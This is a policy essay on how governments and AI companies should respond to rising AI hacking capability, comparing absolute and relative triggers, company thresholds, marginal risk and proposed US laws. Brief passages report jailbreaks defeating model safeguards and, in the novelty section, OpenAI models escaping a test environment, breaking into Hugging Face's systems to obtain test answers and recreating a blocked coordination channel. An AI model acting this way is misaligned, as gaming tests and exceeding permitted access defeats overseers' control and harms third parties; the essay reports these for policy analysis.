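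Open-weight models hadn't caught up with the frontier, because the frontier had moved. The week before, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) had reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete it. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while openly available models had become more capable, which is what a constant lag would produce.

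### The most capable model and the most dangerous one

None of these comparisons measure whether a model will help a criminal. Testers usually want to know the most a model can do, so AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards before comparing them with Kimi K3. Ordinary users get those models with the safeguards on.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

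For deliberate misuse, he seems right. What a criminal can do depends on the best model that will help, which may be noticeably weaker than the best model in existence. Suppose the top closed model scores 170 on some index and reliably refuses criminals, while the top open-weight model scores 160 and refuses nobody. Criminals would then gain from a new open-weight model that scores 165, but not from a closed model that scores 180 and still refuses them. The best freely available model is therefore often the most useful baseline for misuse, and some companies have policies of comparing new models with a similar baseline.

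This depends on the closed model's safeguards working. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques, and the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. But the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject. A company can fix a closed model after such a discovery, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

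Papadatos's remark applies less well to harm that a model causes without being asked. If a model might attack real systems on its own during a test, the most capable model may well be the riskiest, even if its developer has never released it.

Open weights help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

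## The case for responding to absolute capability

Because hospitals adapt more slowly than ransomware gangs, they have to start preparing well before the gangs get a dangerous model. This is the main reason for absolute triggers, which set off a safeguard or restriction when models reach a given level of ability. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The harm people can do with a model depends on what it lets them do to the world.
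2. A model that is on trend, or level with a rival, can do as much harm as an equally capable model that isn't.
3. Preparing for that harm takes time.
4. So governments and companies should tie their response to a level of capability, and begin before any model reaches it.

In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Philip Fox defends the second step. Even if Mythos Preview was on trend, Fox argues, this shows how steep the trend is. Some sceptics said that earlier models could already do similar things in December. Fox replies that calling an ability old after four months is evidence of how fast progress is. For years people dismissed the hacking risk because it showed up only in benchmarks. That argument sounded reasonable, then suddenly stopped being convincing. Fox worries that the same could happen with biological weapons, where mistakes would be harder to undo.

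This argument seems right as a reply to anyone who is reassured that a model's capabilities are on trend. But it concerns how dangerous the model is and doesn't establish which response would help. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, hospitals are in just as much danger, but withholding a second model may do little to protect them.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, warn that judging each model only against earlier ones can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Suppose a company releases any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk from the best model already available. Seven releases that each add the full 10% would almost double the risk, even though every model met the company's rule.

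There is good evidence that preparation is slow, at least for software. Just Security noted after the Mythos announcement that organisations have for years taken weeks to months to install patches.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can build defences against it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner proposes using the buffer this way as an alternative to keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands for ever.

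Toner distinguishes frontier targets, which move as the best models improve, from fixed-capability targets, which don't. Someone worried about a race to build superhuman AI can concentrate on the few companies with the largest computing clusters, but someone worried about novices attacking the power grid has to restrict a fixed level of capability, which keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

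There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the wide release of a new ability, or researchers can forecast it earlier. If the defences take P years to build, the lag before wide availability is G years, and the frontier rises by r points a year, then work has to start when the frontier is at

L − r × (P − G)

where L is the dangerous level. For defences that take 18 months, a six-month lag and the current 14 ECI points a year, that is 14 points below the dangerous level. If progress doubled in speed, it would be 28 points below. So even people who care only about a fixed level need to know the trend and the lag, because these determine when to start.

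In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor said open-weight models were about six months from catching up with Mythos Preview. Fox thought one to two years was more realistic. If Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as having caught up, it took about seven months.

Some organisations can use the buffer better than others. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, described the six-month lag as a possible window for defenders but asked who counts as a defender. Fox noted that no company or government in Europe was known to have access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. An organisation without access can install other people's patches but can't use the model to search its own software for vulnerabilities.

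Much of the work Toner suggests doesn't need the newest model, or any AI at all. Governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, plan how the economy would recover from a major attack, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

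Toner admits the strategy could fail. Someone might discover a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end the buffer overnight. Several threats could also arrive together. She doesn't claim the strategy would work against AI systems that try to take control themselves, since people have no experience of adapting to that.

### Thresholds in company policies

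AI companies used absolute triggers before governments did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies companies had published by December 2025. When a model reaches a threshold, the company has to add safeguards, protect the model's weights better, or stop.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body, explains why companies mostly chose capability over training compute or estimated risk. Compute is the easiest to measure, but a model trained with more of it isn't always more dangerous. Estimates of risk are closest to what people care about, but nobody can make them reliably. Capability is a better guide to danger than compute and easier to measure than risk. Meta instead starts from specific disasters and asks whether a model would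 make them possible.

Most companies have settled on versions of the same two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches one when it can give people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, and the other when it can carry out a whole attack without human help. The table paraphrases some of the wordings in force in January 2026.

| Company | What a model has to be able to do |
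|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Automate complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Find and exploit flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal |
| Meta | Break into a company-sized network that follows best security practice, with no human help |
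| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what public research and tools allow |
| Magic, a coding-AI startup | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws at least tenfold, among other tests |

Some of these thresholds are partly relative. Amazon's baseline rises as public tools improve, so a model that crosses the threshold today might not cross it next year. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons works more like an absolute level, because it compares the help a model gives with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

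Whether a model meets a threshold also depends heavily on the threshold's wording. The models that solved AISI's Zero Energy network seem to meet OpenAI's "High" threshold, if a network with strong security but missing updates counts as reasonably well protected. The result doesn't show that they meet Meta's threshold, whose example is a fully patched network.

A company that waits until a model reaches a capability threshold before designing safeguards will be late, and some rules account for this. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, but during development for those with "Critical" capability. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached.

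### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly used training compute to decide which models a law covers. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier bill in spring 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

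In California, compute only determines who has to comply. Large developers must publish their own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, so the state lets each company decide what level of capability is dangerous.

A compute threshold sets an absolute limit on operations, but the capability developers can get from that many operations keeps rising. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, as Fogelson and colleagues assume, a model that takes twice California's limit to train today could be matched by one trained under the limit in about eight months. By Ho and colleagues' formula, the best model anyone could train just under the limit improves by about four ECI points a year. Increasingly capable models would therefore fall outside the law unless someone lowers the limit.

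Compute thresholds suit Toner's frontier targets much better, because the largest training runs will probably remain expensive. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using compute as a first filter and then comparing the model with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have changed materially.

### The 2026 measures in Washington

The federal government moved towards controlling AI model releases in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most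 advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Thirty days may be enough to test a model, but it is a short time to prepare for one, given how long organisations take to install patches. Outsiders also can't tell what level of ability triggers a restriction. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials wouldn't disclose the details.

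Congress was working on its own rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that Mythos Preview's hacking ability had moved her to support it. Seven weeks later, the two representatives introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject.

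By 4 December there were three serious bills, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
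| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At the current pace, the top ECI score would rise by 21 points in that time, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

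A proposal from Anthropic that leaked in October came closest to a pure harm trigger. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the proposal would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

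The dispute shows that an absolute trigger needn't be strict. If officials must wait until they can prove that a disaster is close, they lose the preparation time the trigger was meant to give them.

### Limits on the pace of progress

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to AI development. A bound on the rate of growth is a kind of relative trigger, because its baseline is what earlier models could do.

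A big advantage of a rate limit is that nobody has to know which capability level is dangerous. If a limit cut progress from 14 ECI points a year to seven, the time between any two levels would double. But the frontier would still reach every level eventually, so the limit helps only if people use the extra time well.

Rates of progress are also harder to define than levels of capability, because progress can speed up on one scale but not on another. A company could choose benchmarks on which its progress looked slow. Limits on inputs avoid this problem because computing operations can be counted, although better algorithms would let companies make more progress with the same amount of computing.

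A California bill introduced in early December, SB 27, relies mainly on inputs. From April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power that very large developers can spend on frontier AI research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. The rules would apply to developers that had spent over $1 billion on such research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. Mowshowitz (2026, *RTFB*) also supports it and says it could lead to speed limits and even absolute limits on capability.

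### Saturated tests

One objection to absolute triggers is that nobody can measure capability levels well enough. The Frontier Model Forum concedes much of this, noting that models may have seen the answers to public tests in training, that developers give them different tools, and that cyber ranges usually have no defenders. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly objects in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the evaluations of severe risks in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law depend on methods that don't yet exist.

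A saturated test can't rank the strongest models, but it shows that they can all do its tasks. It can therefore still trigger a response if those tasks are as hard as the dangerous one. Most saturated tests are easier than that, though, and harder ones take time to build and, like Zero Energy, may soon be saturated too.

Regulators can allow for some of the remaining error by setting a cautious trigger. If the trigger is at least one success in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30% would set it off 97% of the time, but a model with a true success rate of only 5% would also set it off 40% of the time. Such false alarms matter much less if the response is another month of testing than if it is a ban.

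The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including trials that compare people using the model with people using a search engine. This makes errors in any one test matter less, but companies still have to decide what counts as "significant" help.

### Lines that go stale

A fixed capability threshold can also become outdated. A model that crosses it may no longer be dangerous if defences have improved, and restricting expensive models may no longer achieve anything if cheap ones cross it too.

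Better defences are the easier problem, because testers can update the target. Meta's threshold already moves to some extent, since "best practice" changes as security improves. But the Forum warns that there is little agreement on what best practice is.

The capability threshold can stay the same when cheap models reach it, even as the response changes. Before any model has the ability, governments can pay for defences. While only a few closed models have it, companies can limit access and give defenders a head start. Once anyone can download a model with the ability, restricting closed models does much less, but hospitals still need help with patching and recovery. A law that prescribes the same restriction at every stage would become outdated, even if it set the right threshold.

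### Evidence of harm

Thresholds may also correspond too loosely to actual harm. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* says many people expected that somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4, open models would become too dangerous to release because of the misinformation they could produce. That didn't happen, partly because factors other than model capability limit misinformation. The post accepts that hacking may be a real red line, but a history of false alarms makes the next warning less convincing.

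Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, find weaknesses in the companies' thresholds for hacking. Many thresholds focus on spectacular new attacks and could miss a large increase in ordinary ones. The companies define them with vague words like "meaningful" and often don't say whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. They also treat a model just below a threshold as safe and one just above it as dangerous, without estimating how likely harm is in either case.

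They propose estimating risk with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain facts, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which facts affect which others. Each node has a probability for every combination of the facts that lead into it. New evidence, such as a test result, changes the probabilities of the nodes connected to it.

In a small invented network, for example, whether an attack using a model succeeds depends on whether the model is really capable of the attack and whether the target has installed its updates. With a capable model, the attack succeeds 50% of the time against targets without updates and 10% of the time against targets that have them. With an incapable model, the figures are 10% and 2%.

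| Stage | Chance the model is capable | Share of targets with updates | Chance the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 30% | 60% | 11% |
| The model passes a test | 66% | 60% | 19% |
| More targets install updates | 66% | 90% | 10% |

Capable models pass the test 90% of the time and incapable ones 20% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, passing it raises the chance that the model is capable from 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%. If the limit on acceptable risk were 15%, the test result would trigger a response and the updates would end it, even though the model never changed.

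So the method also addresses part of the complaint about stale lines. It still uses an absolute trigger, but one based on risk instead of capability. It also shows which change would help most, such as improving updates or limiting access.

The numbers are hard to find. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. Somebody also has to maintain the network as attackers change their methods. The example reduces each fact to yes or no, which leaves out partial successes. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, where there is more evidence than for most AI risks, but they haven't shown that such a network can predict attacks.

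Even with good probability estimates, somebody would still have to set a threshold for how much risk is too much. Jackson and colleagues say that this is a question for society rather than a statistical one.

### Resilience instead of restrictions

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI makes misuse more dangerous but oppose relying mainly on restricting releases. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's risks justified extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. By that standard, the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models was fairly extraordinary, because the government used executive power against a company that makes tools rather than against attackers.

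Proponents of responding to absolute capability argue that nuclear controls work as well as they do because weapons need enriched uranium, and that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. Rivals can match a frontier model within months. To keep an ability scarce for longer, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and then ordinary access to closed ones, and each new technology could lead to further controls. A defence that depends on scarcity could also collapse after a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper.

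Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help schools, hospitals and power companies find their own weaknesses, and to pay people who report flaws. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a related case but presented adaptation as a complement to restrictions on models.

Their main precedent is automatic tools, including fuzzers, which feed programs unusual inputs to make them crash. For years, these tools have been far better than unaided people at finding some flaws. Anyone could download them, yet they became mostly a defensive technology. This is good evidence that a superhuman ability to find flaws needn't lead to disaster. It is weaker evidence about models like Mythos Preview, whose clearest advance was in writing exploits, or about agents that carry out a whole intrusion.

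Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that earlier transitions were painful. When the internet was new, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They think testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time, and that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. Toner wants only limited delays and puts most of her hope in defences. Both proposals are compatible with absolute triggers, because reaching a capability level can trigger either spending on hospitals or a ban.

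People still disagree about how much a few extra months would help, which depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose a hospital group has 500 vulnerable systems and fixes 50 a month. A six-month buffer leaves 200 exposed, and three more months would cut that to 50. If the group fixes only five a month, the extra three months reduce the number from 470 to 455. Delay barely helps the slower group, which mainly needs more money and staff.

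Kapoor and Narayanan think American governments have often behaved like the slower group. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while the president can act alone to restrict a few companies. This makes restrictions tempting even where defences would do more good.

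## The case for responding to relative capability

Restricting a model can also fail if anyone can download an equally capable one from another company. The company that withholds its model may then lose customers without stopping any criminals. People therefore argue that the response should depend on how a model compares with something else, usually the models people can already get, the models people already understand, or the defences it would face.

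### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond a baseline. When the baseline is the best model a criminal could use instead, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Safeguards against misuse are worth having only if they prevent harm.
2. A criminal whom one model refuses can switch to an equally capable model that refuses less.
3. Safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users.
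4. So a company can relax safeguards that no longer change what criminals can do.

The third step can require a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors.

Several companies have written versions of this argument into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of thirteen published policies refer to the argument, some only by implication. Three of the six have changed or come under review since the brief appeared in October 2025.

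| Company | Version | How other models count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Promises some safeguards whatever rivals do, but makes stronger ones depend on rivals' conduct or on its own lead |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | May treat a release as adding little risk if similarly capable public models have few safeguards |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
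| Meta | February 2025 | Counts a model as critical only if a disaster wouldn't happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers how much a model helps beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Looks for significant help beyond public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

OpenAI reasons that a rival's unsafe release would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for relaxing those safeguards. The company would have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still protect its model better than the rival did.

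OpenAI was still using this framework on 1 September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. Two weeks earlier, it had promised to revise the framework. It had also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It justified the slowdown by what its own models could do and had done, rather than by how they compared with anyone else's.

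Anthropic has moved further towards relative standards. Its old policy let it lower its safeguards if another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy started from strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals didn't follow. Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing safeguards but dropped its commitment to pause when it couldn't make a model safe enough.

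Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The policy also makes the comparison with other companies harder to use as an excuse. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If a marginal-risk argument is a major factor in a decision to proceed, both Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve.

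Williams and Freund think weaker commitments with more openness are better than a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have honoured. The old clause gave the company a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. But they worry that publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable alongside a new release will alarm people much less than a pause would have. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness.

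### What a company has to establish

Before it relaxes a safeguard on these grounds, a company has to establish that the rival model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues think all three are hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it couldn't say for certain whether its own model had passed a danger threshold, and it would know much less about a rival's model. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders who test the model may not notice them.

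If a company had an independent 80% chance of being right about each point, it would be right about all three only 51% of the time. Its errors would probably also be biased, since a company that wants to release a model has reason to overrate its rival's abilities and underrate its rival's safeguards.

Even a perfect assessment of the rival would leave the third point unresolved. Suppose 1,000 people want to commit a crime that either of two equally capable models could help with. One model is free to download and has no safeguards, but only 600 of the 1,000 know about it and can get it running. The free model makes the other model's safeguards less valuable, but if those safeguards work, removing them would help 400 more people. Some criminals might also gain from using both models, because each is better at different steps.

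The argument is weaker still for accidents. Suppose a careless company's model gives one user in 100,000 advice that seriously harms them. With 10 million users, the company would harm 100 people. If a company with 90 million users then relaxed its safeguards to the same level, it would harm another 900, even though its model would be no worse than the first. Similarly, if one AI system has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with an independent 1% chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%.

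Comparing with competitors can also lower everyone's standards. If one company drops its safeguards, all the others have a reason to drop theirs, although OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow the weakening of its own. European transport regulators instead use comparison to keep standards from falling, by requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

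Meta's test can also fail when two companies release equally capable models in the same week. Either model alone might be enough to make a disaster possible, in which case neither is essential and neither counts as critical. Williams and colleagues describe a similar puzzle in law. A worker has jobs in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Avoiding any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

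### How total risk can rise unnoticed

The same problem can build up over years if all developers advance at the same pace. Suppose five companies release new models every year that match each other in capability, and criminals can use any of them. The chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% in the first year and grows by half each year as the models improve.

| Year | Extra risk compared with rivals | Chance of an attack that year | Chance of at least one attack so far |
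|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | None | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | None | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| 4 | None | 3.4% | 7.9% |
| 5 | None | 5.1% | 12.6% |
| 6 | None | 7.6% | 19.2% |

Every company can honestly report every year that its model adds nothing to the risk, because criminals could use one of the other four models instead. The yearly risk has risen more than sevenfold even though no company has made a mistake or broken a rule.

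If one company withheld its models, the last column wouldn't change. If all five had stopped at the first year's level, the chance of an attack over the six years would have been 5.9% instead of 19.2%. So each company can correctly conclude from the comparison with rivals that acting alone would achieve nothing, but the comparison can't settle whether the companies should act together or whether a government should make them.

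A fixed baseline would reveal the problem. Each release raises the yearly risk by 50% compared with the previous model, but the sixth release raises it by 6.6 percentage points compared with the models of year 1. Anthropic's threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons suggests such a baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This stops the starting point from drifting upwards and keeps the main advantage of marginal risk, which is that people can test what a model adds without estimating the total risk of a catastrophe.

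### Measuring the distance to harm

Comparing a model with other models still leaves out the person using it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that evaluators should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm. It compares the harm to a gate and the actor's money, skills, materials and contacts to the rungs of a ladder leading up to it, where AI can add some of the missing rungs.

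Suppose an attack has ten steps. A novice can do two of them, a criminal gang can do six, and a state can do all ten. A model that provides four steps that neither the novice nor the gang can do makes no difference to the state and leaves the novice four steps short, but it enables the gang to complete the attack. A test that gave the model a single danger score would not show this, nor would a test that used only novices.

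Biology shows why the remaining obstacles matter, because models have helped people over one and left others in place. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 people tried multi-stage work in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed it.

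CSIS wants evaluators to report the harm and the actor they have in mind, the bottleneck the model eases, how much faster, easier or more reliable it makes the attack, what obstacles remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders. This would be much more informative than a benchmark score. It would also be expensive, because testers would need separate trials for novices, experts, organisations and states. Evaluators would also have to define the baseline as the tools the actor had on a fixed date. Otherwise, each new open-weight model would become part of the baseline and make the next one look less dangerous.

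### The argument from novelty

Some people think caution belongs mainly at the frontier. Once people have used a model for a year, they know roughly what can go wrong with it, but a model with new abilities may cause harm that nobody has thought of. If its developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw the model.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes an unspoken consensus among American companies to release open models that are behind the frontier and keep their best models closed. OpenAI released its open model GPT-OSS two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. Meta delayed its largest open model and cited new safety concerns as a reason to keep its most capable models to itself.

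The article accepts that risks at the frontier may be unfamiliar but opposes the policy. It argues that governments should restrict an open model only when they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce in a less burdensome way. Otherwise, it argues, everyone who needs a capable model will have to rent it from a few large companies, without being able to inspect it, adapt it or keep their data private. It would accept outside testing before release, with the results going to governments.

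There is good evidence that frontier models produce surprises. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get the answers to the test they were taking. Weeks earlier, according to the CSIS analysis, OpenAI had stopped models from using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits, but it then resumed training, and the models recreated the channel within days. The article's claim that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages was also out of date within months.

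But a well-understood danger can still do more harm every year. The autumn's attackers mostly used cheap models against old weaknesses, so people looking only for new risks would have missed them. If an attack does $10,000 of damage and the number of attackers rises from 100 to 10,000, the damage rises from $1 million to $100 million, even though there is nothing new to learn about the attack.

Older models also don't become safer when the frontier moves past them. Mythos Preview was at the frontier of hacking in April and well behind it by September, but it could still do everything it could do in April. Novelty is a reason to test a model for longer and watch its first users closely, but a model doesn't become less risky as it grows familiar unless people use what they have learned to build defences.

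### The balance between attackers and defenders

How much harm a hacking ability does depends on who gets it first and who can use it faster. A software company that finds a flaw before anyone else can fix it and make its software safer, but a criminal who finds the same flaw first may use it to disable a hospital's computers.

Suppose attackers and defenders are each searching for a flaw, and either could find it at any time. The chance that defenders find it first and install a fix before attackers find it is

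d / (a + d) × e^(−a × w)

where a and d are the rates at which attackers and defenders find such flaws, and w is the time it takes to write and install the fix. The table starts from an invented case in which attackers take 12 months on average to find a flaw, defenders take four, and fixing it takes two.

| Situation | Attackers' search | Defenders' search | Time to fix | Flaws fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
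| Before AI | 12 months | 4 months | 2 months | 63% |
| Only defenders have AI | 12 months | 0.4 months | 2 months | 82% |
| Both have AI | 1.2 months | 0.4 months | 2 months | 14% |
| Both have AI and fixes are faster too | 1.2 months | 0.4 months | 0.2 months | 63% |

In the third row, defenders still search three times as fast as attackers, as they did before AI, so a comparison of the two sides' models would show no change. But the share of flaws that defenders fix in time has fallen from 63% to 14%, because fixing hasn't sped up along with everything else. The second row shows the value of a head start like Project Glasswing's, and the fourth shows that the damage isn't inevitable.

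So a lot depends on whether defenders can speed up the whole process. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts they can soon. According to Martin, Chismon argued in September that attackers can use AI much more freely than defenders. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but defenders often have no such signal, and they work on live systems, where a bad update can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

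An attacker can profit even if 99% of attempts fail. But if a defensive agent makes 1,000 changes and 99% succeed, its owner may have to answer for ten outages. The defender therefore needs to supervise its agent, while the attacker can leave a far less reliable one unsupervised.

Chismon recommends that defenders start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports, and consider how much an automated action could affect and whether they could reverse it. He thinks autonomous defence will take time and research. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, gives a more hopeful view of how AI could strengthen systems and detect threats. The two views are compatible because Chismon's is mostly about what defenders can safely let AI do now, while the AISI paper's is about what AI could eventually do for them.

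### Whether faster patching could make hacking unprofitable

Gloudemans (2026), in *Another possible cyberequilibrium?*, suggests that models like Mythos could leave defenders better off. Attackers usually want to save a valuable exploit for the right moment, such as the start of a war. If defenders find and fix flaws quickly, the exploit will probably stop working before then, so it may not be worth looking for. The economist Tyler Cowen, who published the idea on his blog, called it interesting but said he wouldn't wish to bet on it.

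If good moments arrive at random, once every M months on average, and an exploit lasts L months, the chance that the attacker gets to use it is

1 − e^(−L/M)

If a good moment to use an exploit comes once a year on average, an exploit that lasts three years has a 95% chance of being useful, and one that lasts a month has an 8% chance. But AI also makes exploits cheaper to find. If the cost of finding one falls from $100 to a thirteenth of that, the cost per usable exploit falls from about $105 to $96, so even the drop from three years to a month doesn't quite cancel out the savings. Hacking becomes less worthwhile only if the chance of using an exploit falls by a larger factor than the cost of finding one.

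The argument is also stronger for spies and armies than for thieves. A ransomware gang can make money in almost any week, so an exploit that lasts a month would still be useful 99% of the time. Gloudemans considers ransomware and data theft less important and expects large businesses to have good automated patching within a few years. Smaller organisations, such as local hospitals, may have to wait longer.

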